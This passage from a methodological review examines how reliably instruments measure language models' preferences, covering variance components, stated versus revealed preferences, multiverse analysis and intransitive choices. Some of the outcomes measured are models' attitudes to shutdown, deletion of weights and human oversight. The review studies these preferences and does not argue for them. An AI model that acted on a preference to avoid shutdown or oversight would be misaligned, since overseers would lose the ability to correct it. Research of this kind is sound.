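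- Forced choice is the pairwise question of Mazeika and colleagues, in their wording and with Thurstone scores.
- The quantitative ramp tells the model to collect as many points as possible, but one of the options also carries the outcome as a cost. The cost rises on a numbered scale, and the score is the level at which the model stops taking the points.
- The qualitative ramp works the same way but describes the levels in words.
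- The exchange-rate question asks the model directly for the rate at which it would trade one outcome against another. The score is the logarithm of its answer.
- Self-prediction asks the model to predict a forced choice that it is about to make.

A higher score always means the model is more willing to accept the outcome. Each instrument had only one wording, so any effect Hung attributes to an instrument includes the effect of its wording.

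### What the variance components show

Because of the gaps in the other three models' scores, including Claude's, the estimates cover only GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Differences between identical runs |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Instruments reorder the outcomes in the same way for every model |
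| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | A model's own ordering changes with the instrument |
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Ordering common to all models and instruments |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's own ordering, stable across instruments |

To find how much of what distinguishes one model from another depends on the instrument, Hung divides the three-way component by the sum of the three-way and the model-by-outcome components:

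0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

This is the study's main result: 87.6 per cent of the model-specific variation changes with the instrument. The generalizability coefficient for five instruments and five repeats uses the same components:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient falls to 0.051. Hung concludes that a single-instrument study reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. That estimate is a little low for studies that repeat their questions, because the projected coefficient for ten repeats is 0.109. Even with unlimited repeats, the coefficient for one instrument could not exceed 0.124.

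Hung's coefficient of 0.348 shows how reliably the instruments capture a model's differences from the others, because the formula counts only the model-by-outcome component as signal. This is narrower than Hung's description of it as the reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes. The five models resembled one another closely (their average profiles correlated at 0.62 to 0.95), so there was little difference to detect.

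A researcher who wants to know how a single model orders the outcomes can count the common ordering as signal too. The signal is then 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, but the instrument-by-outcome component now belongs in the error, because it reorders the outcomes for that model as well:

0.2162 / (0.2162 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

With one instrument and unlimited repeats, the result is 0.30. So the five instruments together give a moderately reliable ranking for a single model, but one instrument alone gives a poor one. Both figures are much higher than Hung's from the same data.

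### A simulated study with no instrument effect

The estimate of 87.6 per cent needs a baseline, because noise and the scoring methods can produce an apparent instrument effect even when none exists. Hung simulated 200 studies the same size as the real one. In each, every model had one fixed profile that determined its answers on all five instruments, so the true instrument effect was zero.

The estimates from these synthetic studies averaged 0.278. Hung attributes this average to the unequal precision of the scoring methods, since a Thurstone fit uses 30 comparisons per score and a ramp uses only a few levels. The 95th percentile was 0.365 and the maximum was 0.442, so an estimate of 0.3 from this design would not have been evidence of an instrument effect. The real estimate, 0.876, was higher than all 200 synthetic estimates.

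The baseline depends on how much the invented profiles differ between models. If real models are more alike than the invented ones, their model-by-outcome component is smaller and a fair baseline would be higher, but it would have to be far higher to reach 0.876.

Hung also recomputed the result without each instrument in turn, without each model in turn, and without four outcomes whose ramps graded something other than intensity, such as a delay. The estimates ranged from 0.777 to 0.934. These checks matter most for Gemini, which gave an exchange rate of exactly zero in 96 per cent of its answers. Standardising a nearly constant profile divides it by a tiny standard deviation, so a few stray answers become large scores and inflate the three-way interaction. But the estimate stayed above 0.78 without Gemini and above 0.81 without the exchange-rate question, so this problem does not explain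 the result.

The same components give the number of instruments that a reliable profile would need. At five repeats, a coefficient of 0.8 requires

n = 4 × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / 0.0279 = 37.5

or about 38 instruments. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. For the broader question of how one model orders the outcomes, the same calculation gives 11 instruments.

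### Results for single outcomes

Hung then repeated the analysis for each outcome separately. Here the coefficient shows whether the instruments agree on which models accept that outcome more readily.

| Outcome | Variance between models | Model-by-instrument variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
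| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Memory between conversations | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Deletion of weights | 0 | 0.683 | 0 |

The freedom to leave a distressing conversation and reductions in computing power also had coefficients of zero. Only human oversight reached 0.8, the usual standard for decisions about individual cases. Its high coefficient means that the instruments produced similar results about which models accept oversight more, not that models welcome it.

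Three of the four zeros concern decisions a company has already made. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, and some Claude models can already end distressing conversations. A zero means that these instruments could not separate one model from another, so models may still care about these outcomes. Each coefficient is calculated from five models, so a repeat of the study could easily change the order of items in the middle of the list.

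### Agreement within families of instrument

Averaged over all eight models, the scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the scores from the two ramps correlated at 0.86. There was no agreement between the two families of methods. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the quantitative ramp and at −0.29 with the qualitative one.

Hung had predicted only positive correlations. Both negative ones involve the qualitative ramp. The original study supplied wording only for unfavourable outcomes, so Hung wrote the favourable version, and a mistake there could have reversed the scores.

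However, an error in that ramp alone is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Reversing its scores would change −0.29 to 0.29, but it would also change the correlation between the two ramps from 0.86 to −0.86. If both ramps had the error, reversing their scores would only change the correlation between forced choice and the quantitative ramp from 0.01 to −0.01, so those two methods remain unrelated in either case.

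High agreement within a family may also come from a shared habit of answering. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires. Many questionnaires contain reversed items, so a talkative person should agree with "I am talkative" and disagree with "I am quiet". People's scores on the two kinds of item correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. The models' scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, because a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Response habits accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16 per cent in people's. A questionnaire without reversed items would have made these models look very consistent.

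### Do the instruments belong to one population?

The projection of 38 instruments treats Hung's five as random draws from a population of equally good ways to measure a preference. The five probably don't meet Messing's exchangeability condition. A threshold for giving up points depends on how much the model values points as well as on the outcome, and an exchange rate requires a number that a forced choice doesn't elicit. Averaging 38 such methods could give a very stable number without a clear meaning.

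The five instruments amount to about three, because Hung concludes that forced choice and self-prediction are better treated as one, and the two ramps are close variants. Adding 30 more versions of forced choice would quickly produce a high coefficient without showing whether the ramps agree.

But the objection applies to general claims about preferences as much as to Hung's statistics. Someone who claims that a model would rather avoid shutdown, without mentioning a method, implies that any reasonable method would show this preference. If the methods measure different things, they have to say which method the claim is based on.

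The study is a single-author paper from a research sprint, with all its data collected in 102 minutes through one service that relays requests to the models. The finding that these instruments disagree is strong, but the exact figure of 87.6 per cent applies only to the five models, five wordings and one outcome list tested.

### Refusals are data

Hung sorted every response before scoring it. GPT always gave a usable answer, while Claude did so 63.3 per cent of the time and refused 18.4 per cent of the time. Refusals also varied by instrument, and the exchange-rate question produced usable answers 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.3 per cent for the qualitative ramp. On the exchange-rate items that could be scored, Claude's answer was always zero, which may be a way of refusing to set an exchange rate for the outcome.

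All eight models had first passed a 50-question test meant to exclude models that would not engage. The refusal rate on one instrument is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Excluding refusals changes what a study measures. Suppose that in 100 trials a model picks x 30 times, picks y 10 times and refuses 60 times. It picks x in 75 per cent of the answers it gives. If it would have chosen under pressure each time it refused, its true rate of picking x could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. Reporting all three counts lets readers see how many refusals the 75 per cent excludes.

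Studies also need to separate refusals from technical failures. Hermes, a version of Llama 3.1 that another company trained further, hit the length limit in 32.4 per cent of its responses, which is not evidence about its preferences. These failures also weaken one of Hung's side results. Hermes and the original Llama share the same base model, yet their profiles correlated at only 0.05. Hung takes this as a sign that later training shapes preferences more than the base model does, but concedes that a profile with so many missing answers would not match any other well.

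### Stated and revealed preferences

Hung's instruments all use questions about hypothetical outcomes. Other studies compare what a model says in general with what it chooses in a particular case.

*Alignment Revisited* paired 23 general questions with concrete scenarios. It estimated each model's stated preference from ten paraphrases of the general question, and its revealed preference from how often the model chose the matching option in the scenarios. On average, the two rates differed by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because 84 per cent of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

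Part of that gap is noise, because the study uses the absolute difference between two rates, which chance can make positive even when the underlying rates are equal. If a model answered at random and each rate came from ten answers, the two rates would differ by 0.18 on average. The average difference due to chance is smaller for a model with clear leanings, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole gap. A simulated baseline like Hung's would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

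In some pairs, the general question and the scenario also ask different things. One general question asks what the model believes about other people, namely whether they put looks before money when choosing a partner. The matching scenario instead gives the model a persona, Peter or Kate, who has to choose between two people. In another pair, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and that a self-driving car should swerve into one pedestrian to spare five, but it rejected swerving into two. That contradicts a rule of saving the most lives, but not the model's general answer, which was only about sacrificing one life.

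The study's second measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, which the paper interprets as a deeper change in GPT's internal principles. The measure cannot show this because it gives more weight to shifts that start near 0 or 100 per cent. A 40-point rise scores 0.37 if it goes from 50 to 90 per cent, but 1.22 if it goes from 1 to 41 per cent.

*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that such scenarios are still hypothetical. In its experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. When offered a long and a short version of the same task, models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The comparison held output length constant, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

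One of its experiments compares what models write freely with what they choose. The models first wrote about whatever they liked, and the researchers used a language model to write questions that would draw out similar texts. When the models later had to choose which question to answer, they nearly always picked one of these over real questions from the website Quora, so their choices matched their free writing. Style may partly explain the match, since the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. It is also unclear whether a long task is any burden to a model, so the comparison with economists' experiments, where people win or lose real money, is loose.

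*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts stated and revealed preferences on the same scale. Four models read medical cases, estimated the probability that the patient was ill, and separately chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, a model that treats a missed illness as r times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its estimated probability of illness is above 1 / (1 + r). With r = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. The researchers used many decisions to infer the r that each model acted on, and also asked each model for its r directly.

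The stated costs predicted between 24 and 58 per cent of a model's decisions, and the inferred costs between 61 and 82 per cent. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were used to predict, though fitting only two ratios left little room for overfitting. Some of the models also deferred almost every time in some domains, which made those decisions easy to predict.

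The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When it included a probability of illness, the match rose to between 85 and 100 per cent, but the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Revealed preferences therefore depend on how they are measured, just as stated ones do.

### When a model may answer "equal" or "depends"

One comparison excluded Claude because of its neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* tested what happens when neutral answers are part of the design. It asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, first through abstract questions about pairs of values and then through 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported some values over others. It used Spearman's rho to measure how closely the first (stated) ranking matched the second (revealed) ranking.

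When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, how closely their results matched varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed "equal" and "depends" and those answers were left out of the ranking. With this change, the match was also closer in more capable models, which had not been the case under forced choice. But when the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models.

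The first change removes noise from the ranking by removing forced answers between values that a model treats as equal, which are close to coin tosses. The drop after the second change is harder to interpret. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on nine pairs in ten, only 12 pairs are left, but linking 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15. A correlation near zero may then mean that the rankings contain hardly any information, so it is weak evidence that the model acts against its stated values.

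*Mind the Gap* also put each model's own stated ranking into the system prompt as strict rules for resolving the dilemmas. This brought choices closer to the stated ranking in only a few models. The match got worse in many, and it fell consistently for the Claude models.

### Short and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in one-line decisions and in essays. Models from five open families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The first set of scores, covering 301 values, was based on the values behind the chosen actions. For the second set, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values that mattered most to them, and GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument.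 Values that usually appeared earlier scored higher.

The correlation between the two sets of scores was weak, though somewhat higher in models trained to follow instructions than in versions without that training. Scores from essays with 5 arguments also differed from those from essays with 10 or 20, which were closer to each other.

Noise limits how high such a correlation can be. If the two sets of scores have reliabilities of R₁ and R₂, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(R₁ × R₂). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, two methods that measured exactly the same preference would have a correlation of only 0.63. Noise could explain the result for the OLMo model, whose repeated essays were inconsistent with each other. The order of arguments also follows writing conventions, since an essay may open with the most familiar point. The models are small and date from 2024, so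 the finding is more useful as a caution about the method than as a measurement of current systems.

### Choosing between instruments that disagree

Economists who estimate the value of clean rivers or wildlife have the same problem, since they have no market price to check their estimates against. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply these economists' methods to language models. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. In a separate round, they asked four of the models for the highest tax the household should accept.

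Claude Haiku 4.5 gave contradictory advice when asked how to vote on a tax and when asked for the highest acceptable tax. It recommended a yes vote every time, even at $3,000 for a household earning $75,000. But its typical answers for the highest acceptable tax were between $575 and $1,650 for a household earning $100,000. These answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

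Alexander and Kling check each format against predictions about what should change the answer, rather than averaging the formats. Support should fall as the tax rises, and a policy that includes everything in another policy should be worth at least as much. Haiku's votes failed the first test, which is a reason to distrust them. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed, with their shares of yes votes falling to 0 and 8 per cent at $3,000. Haiku's share stayed flat, which a habit of saying yes could also explain, since Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the answers. Passing the tests shows that a model's answers are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

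The same approach would suit welfare outcomes. On Hung's ramps, a model that gives up points to avoid a mild version of an outcome should also give them up to avoid a severe one, and it should favour the mild version in a forced choice between the two. If an instrument fails this check for an outcome, its results should not count towards a claim about that outcome.

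## Does a finding survive every reasonable choice of design and analysis?

Checks such as Alexander and Kling's can rule out a format that gives senseless answers, but several defensible formats usually remain. A team studying a model's preferences must also choose a template, a context, a scoring formula and a rule for handling refusals. Most studies report one combination of these choices, perhaps with a few checks at the end. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the reasonable combinations and report every result.

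### One data set, 120 results

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method using a published claim from psychology that single women are less religious at fertile times of their cycle, while women in relationships are more religious. The original researchers had questioned 275 women. Before the analysis, they decided which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single.

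Steegen and colleagues collected alternatives for each decision, mostly from the same researchers' other papers, and removed contradictory combinations. That left 120 ways to analyse the same answers. The published analysis had a p-value of 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong in about one of every 80 studies. Only 7 of the 120 analyses had a p-value below 0.05. In a second study with 502 women, 88 of 210 analyses did.

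Steegen and colleagues also put the p-values from the second study in a grid with one cell per combination, and this showed which decisions mattered. The effect on religiosity mostly disappeared when "dating or involved" women counted as being in a relationship, whereas the exclusion rules made little difference. A clearer answer option would remove the decision about relationship status, an improvement they call "deflating" the multiverse. Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan in advance, stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it does not deflate the multiverse, and researchers still report only one combination.

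### The specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, call each combination of choices a specification. Researchers using their method first list the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. They then sort the results from smallest to largest and plot them as a curve, with marks under each point to show the choices behind it. Finally, they test the whole curve at once.

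The test measures how surprising the curve would be if there were no effect. Researchers shuffle the data to remove any real effect, run every specification on the result, and repeat this hundreds of times. The *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) lists three features to compare between the real curve and the shuffled ones: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that have this sign and are significant. If 5 of 500 shuffled data sets give a median at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01.

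A significant result on this test rejects only the idea that the effect is zero in every specification, so the specifications may still disagree. In a worked example on R-universe, a website that hosts packages for the statistical language R, only 8 of 16 specifications showed a significant effect in the expected direction, yet the joint p-value was below 0.001. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* explains that the package's developers held off adding the test for some time because they were unsure when such joint conclusions are appropriate.

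### A worked example with two regions

Suppose a team claims that a model values a life in region P above a life in region Q. It identifies five choices:

- four templates
- two orders, with P or Q as the first option
- three contexts: the bare question, a news article and a vlog script
- two utility models, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone
- two rules for refusals: leave them out, or count each as half a win for both regions

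This makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications. The two utility models give scores in different units, so the team converts each pair of scores into a predicted win rate for P over Q. It then records P's lead, which is how many percentage points that rate is above 50. The table gives invented leads for the Bradley-Terry model with refusals left out.

| Template | Bare, P first | Bare, Q first | News, P first | News, Q first | Vlog, P first | Vlog, Q first |
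|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 7 | 17 | 5 | 5 | −7 |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 3 | −9 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 | −11 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 11 | −1 | −1 | −13 |

Counting refusals as half wins makes a lead smaller but cannot reverse it. If the model refuses a fifth of the time, a lead of 10 becomes 8. Suppose also that the Thurstone scores change each lead by less than half a point. The four specifications in each cell then have the same sign. Since 18 of the 24 cells are positive, 72 of the 96 specifications support the claim.

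To find out which choices reverse the sign, the team compares specifications that differ in only one choice:

| Choice that changes | Pairs compared | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question to vlog | 32 | 20 |
| P first to Q first | 48 | 16 |
| Template 1 to template 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Bare question to news article | 32 | 4 |
| Utility model | 48 | 0 |
| Refusal rule | 48 | 0 |

Option order doesn't really belong on the list, because averaging the two orders is clearly better than using either one alone. Averaging leaves 48 specifications. The leads in the table become 7 to 13 for the bare question, 5 to 11 for the news article and −7 to −1 for the vlog, so all 16 negative results come from the vlog. Changing the template no longer reverses the sign in any context. The smallest leads still need intervals, since even 200 direct choices between the two regions leave a standard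 error of about 3.5 points.

In a variance decomposition of the 24 cells, context accounts for 48 per cent of the variance, order for 45 per cent and template for 6 per cent. These shares show how much each choice affects the result, but not whether the conclusion holds. If every lead were 20 points higher, the shares would be the same, but all 96 specifications would support the claim. A decomposition can also treat the templates as a sample and estimate how much results would vary across new ones, whereas a specification curve describes only the combinations it includes.

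For the joint test, the team needs data in which the regions make no difference. If the model had no regional preference, it would pick the first option equally often whichever region came first. The team can therefore create such data by shuffling the answers between the two orders, within each template and context, and then rerun all the specifications. With thousands of answers, the real curve would almost certainly differ clearly from the curves for the shuffled data, even though a third of the order-averaged specifications contradict the claim.

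The shuffle also treats the four templates as fixed. If the team wants its claim to hold for templates in general, it has to swap P and Q across one whole template at a time. Four templates allow only 16 patterns of swaps, so the p-value could not fall below 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent, however many answers the team collected.

### Choices that need new calls

Templates, orders and contexts change the prompt, so the example needs 24 versions of each question. The utility models and refusal rules only change how the team analyzes stored answers, so all 96 specifications need no more calls than the 24 versions. With 50 outcomes and ten repeats per pair, as in Trhlik and colleagues' utility experiment, the 24 versions take 294,000 calls for one language model. A fourth context would add 98,000 calls.

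A team can test a finding under different analysis choices only if it keeps the full answers, including refusals and cut-off replies. If it stores token probabilities, it can also recalculate the results for other temperatures, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

Testing only a sample of the grid also saves calls. For templates 1 and 3, the team could put P first in the bare question and the vlog, and Q first in the news article, then reverse these orders for templates 2 and 4. This takes 12 versions and 147,000 calls. The average leads in the three contexts are 10, 8 and −4, the same as in the full table, because each choice in the example shifts the lead by a fixed amount. If a template had an unusual effect only in vlogs with P first, the team could miss it or attribute it to something else by testing only half the grid.

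*Navigating the digital spectrum* samples a much larger grid to measure political bias. Its prompts vary in eight respects: the language, the introductory text, the wording of the instruction, whether the question or the options come first, the answer symbols, the arrangement of options and symbols, and the length and wording of any persona. The study draws 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations for each block, meaning one model at one level of numerical precision in one political role (or none). It uses Latin hypercube sampling so that every level of each feature appears about as often as intended. For example, each of the 14 languages appears about 21 times per block.

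Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, but most of the larger models still leaned left-libertarian on average. The study reports how much each feature changes the result, so it is a variance decomposition rather than a specification curve. Its 300 draws are too few to estimate every interaction.

On this questionnaire, a model that always picked the first listed answer would score 4.36 points towards authoritarian in the usual arrangement. Averaging over four arrangements moves such a model to the centre, where it looks moderate. The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre, and its individual answers leaned in no consistent direction. A result that stays near zero in every specification of a multiverse may therefore come from a model that isn't responding to the content of the questions.

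The study also compared direct answers with answers given after free text, but it sampled the combinations for each method separately, so only 12 per model appeared in both. A team planning such a comparison should draw the same combinations for both methods.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a full specification curve for a language model's preferences. One could be built from Schwager and colleagues' 625 prompts per persona and question, or from Labat and colleagues' 5,760 versions of each question, but the teams summarised their results as distances between answers and as rates of consistency.

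### A text-analysis study with 960 combinations

In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran multiverse analyses of three published studies, one of which used language models to classify text. In that study, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) looked for signs of communion, a trait that covers warmth and concern for others, in sentences by German politicians. They tested several classifiers and chose the language model DeepSeek-V3 because it had the best accuracy score among those that passed their checks. They found that politicians from left-leaning parties expressed communion more often.

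Linde and colleagues varied the classifier and its settings, the training data, the sample of sentences and the statistical test, giving 960 combinations. Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original. The choice of classifier mattered more than most other choices, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave much lower estimates than the rest. With a sample of 300 sentences per party, most intervals included zero. That sample has only 2,100 sentences in total, against 15,000 in the original, so the intervals would be wider even if the finding were correct.

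The 960 combinations also do not include the original combination. Linde and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o because they consider models on a company's servers impossible to reproduce. The rule is reasonable, but it means the analysis tests the general finding and not the published estimate.

Many combinations failed outright. One language model, Teuken, could not classify more than half of the sentences in any of its runs, and a smaller model that the team had trained for the task failed completely in 36 cases. Failures were more common for some parties than others, so dropping the failed combinations could bias the comparison, just as dropping refusals can bias a preference study. Linde and colleagues kept the failed combinations on their curves and marked them with stars, and preference studies could do the same.

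### Counting the specifications that agree

After averaging over the two orders, two thirds of the specifications in the regional example support the claim. That share depends on which specifications the team included, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. If the team added a Reddit post and a school essay, and both behaved like the news article, the share would rise to 80 per cent without any change in the model. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, call the mistake of reading such a share as a probability the "illusion of probability". They find it especially tempting with density plots, which show how often each estimate occurs but not which choices produced it. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, also do not treat the frequencies as probabilities, since nobody drew the specifications at random from a population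 of analyses.

Weights can make the share meaningful, as they did for the newspaper's average preference. Suppose a video company uses the model 80 per cent of the time for vlogs and 10 per cent each for bare questions and news articles. The weighted average lead is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.4, and the claim holds for 20 per cent of the company's use.

A large number of poorly chosen specifications can also distort a robustness check. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are fragile. Auspurg (2025) replied that many of these specifications violated the assumptions of the statistical methods, and that the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified ones were removed. Linde and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that almost any finding would look robust across a million specifications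 that each leave out one unremarkable data point.

The usual remedy is to judge the specifications before seeing any results. Linde and colleagues follow a scheme by Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), which allows only equivalent alternatives in the same multiverse. If one option is clearly better, researchers drop the others. If nobody knows which is better, or if the options measure different quantities, researchers analyze each one separately. In the regional example, a template about which outcome is better for the world would need a separate curve.

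Gao and Xiao (2026) automated this screening in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. One AI agent listed the possible choices for a published paper, and a second rejected invalid ones before anyone computed an estimate. The procedure produced 1,755 estimates for ten papers from a leading management journal. Most estimates had the same sign as the published result, but many were not statistically significant. In one paper, 95 per cent of the valid specifications kept the published direction, but only 3 per cent were also significant. In three papers, the screening agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid. An agent can misjudge validity, as a person can, so readers need to see the rejected choices as well as the surviving ones.

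Results from a multiverse are also correlated. In the regional example, the four specifications for each prompt version use the same answers, so 96 agreeing results count for far less than 96 independent confirmations. The joint test accounts for this by running every shuffled data set through all the specifications, which preserves the correlations.

Post-selection inference uses the same idea to guard against false positives when researchers look at every result and then emphasise one. In one version, researchers record the largest test statistic from each shuffled curve and call a real specification significant only if its statistic exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima. With 96 independent tests, the threshold would be about 3.5 standard errors. If the four analyses of each prompt version were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be 24 tests, and the threshold would be about 3.1.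 A result above the threshold is unlikely to be due to chance, even if other specifications give different results.

Linde, Sun and Chan recommend interpreting each estimate together with the choices behind it. They cite a review by Modrák (2026), which found that researchers paid little attention to individual specifications in about a quarter of multiverse analyses. The curve can make this hard because there may be too many specifications to plot. Simonsohn and colleagues' best-known example, on whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, had 1,728 specifications, of which they could plot only 250. Linde, Sun and Chan instead propose a decision tree that splits the specifications by the most important choices and omits the other choices. For the regional example with the orders averaged, the tree would have a single split between the vlog and the other two contexts.

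How to handle a fragile choice depends on what makes it fragile. Steegen and colleagues attribute reversals to gaps in theory or measurement that better questions could close, and the effect of option order fits that description. The effect of the vlog does not, because people use models to write vlogs as well as news articles. Removing the vlog from the grid would make the curve look more robust, but it would limit the claim to the bare question and the news article.

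## Does a model have one ordering of outcomes or several?

Averaging over contexts can hide a reversal, as it would for the vlog in the regional example. It can also produce preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), even when the choices in each context follow a consistent ordering. Most studies treat such circles as noise around one ordering, but a model that switches between several orderings can produce them too.

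### How consistent orderings add up to a cycle

Suppose a model advises a city on whether to build a hospital, a park or a bridge, and answers from one of three orderings, each a third of the time:

1. hospital, park, bridge
2. park, bridge, hospital
3. bridge, hospital, park

The hospital beats the park in orderings 1 and 3, so it wins 67 per cent of the time. The park beats the bridge just as often, and so does the bridge against the hospital. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the 18th century. A Bradley-Terry fit, which gives each outcome one score, would score all three equally and predict 50 per cent for every pair, as if the model were indifferent.

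Two orderings can't do this if the model follows each one without error, because the more frequent one wins every comparison. They can if the model follows one firmly and the other loosely. Suppose that 40 per cent of answers come from the ordering hospital, park, bridge, with gaps of 4 between neighbouring scores, and 60 per cent from the reverse ordering, with gaps of 1:

| Choice | Firm ordering (40%) | Loose ordering (60%) | Overall |
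|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital over park | 98% | 27% | 55% |
| Park over bridge | 98% | 27% | 55% |
| Bridge over hospital | 0% | 88% | 53% |

The loose ordering is more common, but it is decisive enough to win only the pair with the widest gap.

If a model chose at random in every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. Measured rates are lower and depend on the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers and found rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Cycles were rarer in the financial choices tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where transitivity (the absence of cycles) was between 0.957 and 1.

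### Testing for a single ordering

Choices can contradict a single ordering without forming a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that if x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then

P(x beats z) ≥ max( P(x beats y), P(y beats z) )

If x beats y 80 per cent of the time and y beats z 70 per cent of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 65 per cent would break this condition, though the preferences would not form a cycle. Any statistical model that gives each outcome one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution satisfies the condition, because the win rate rises with the gap between two scores, and the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps.

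Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a model has one ordering of outcomes or several. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four lists of 50 items. For three of the lists, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The fourth list came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about which pedestrian a self-driving car should hit. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each list under four prompts and in both orders, with repeats.

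To run the test, Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by their average win rate against the others. For every triple, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of the larger of the other two win rates (top over middle and middle over bottom), then averaged these shortfalls. Sampling noise creates some shortfall even with a single ordering. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve on which the win rate can only rise with the gap between two items' averages, then drew 1,000 artificial data sets from it with the same number of answers per pair.

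The real shortfall was larger than this baseline in nearly all combinations of model and list. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess also appeared when Chawla and colleagues looked at one prompt and one order at a time, so pooling prompts doesn't explain it. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

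The answer labels remain a possible cause of cycles. According to the published algorithm, the program drew two random letters once for each pair and reused them in every prompt and both orders. If a model favours certain letters, the same bias would affect the pair in every condition. Among three equally liked items, such biases would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

A language model can also fail the test of strong stochastic transitivity while having a single ordering of outcomes. Chawla and colleagues list Thurstone's model among those the test rejects, but that holds only if every outcome has the same variance. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8. The first beats the second 84 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 63 per cent of the time, and the first beats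 the third 75 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 84 per cent, so the third outcome's high variance causes a violation.

### The mixture Bradley-Terry model

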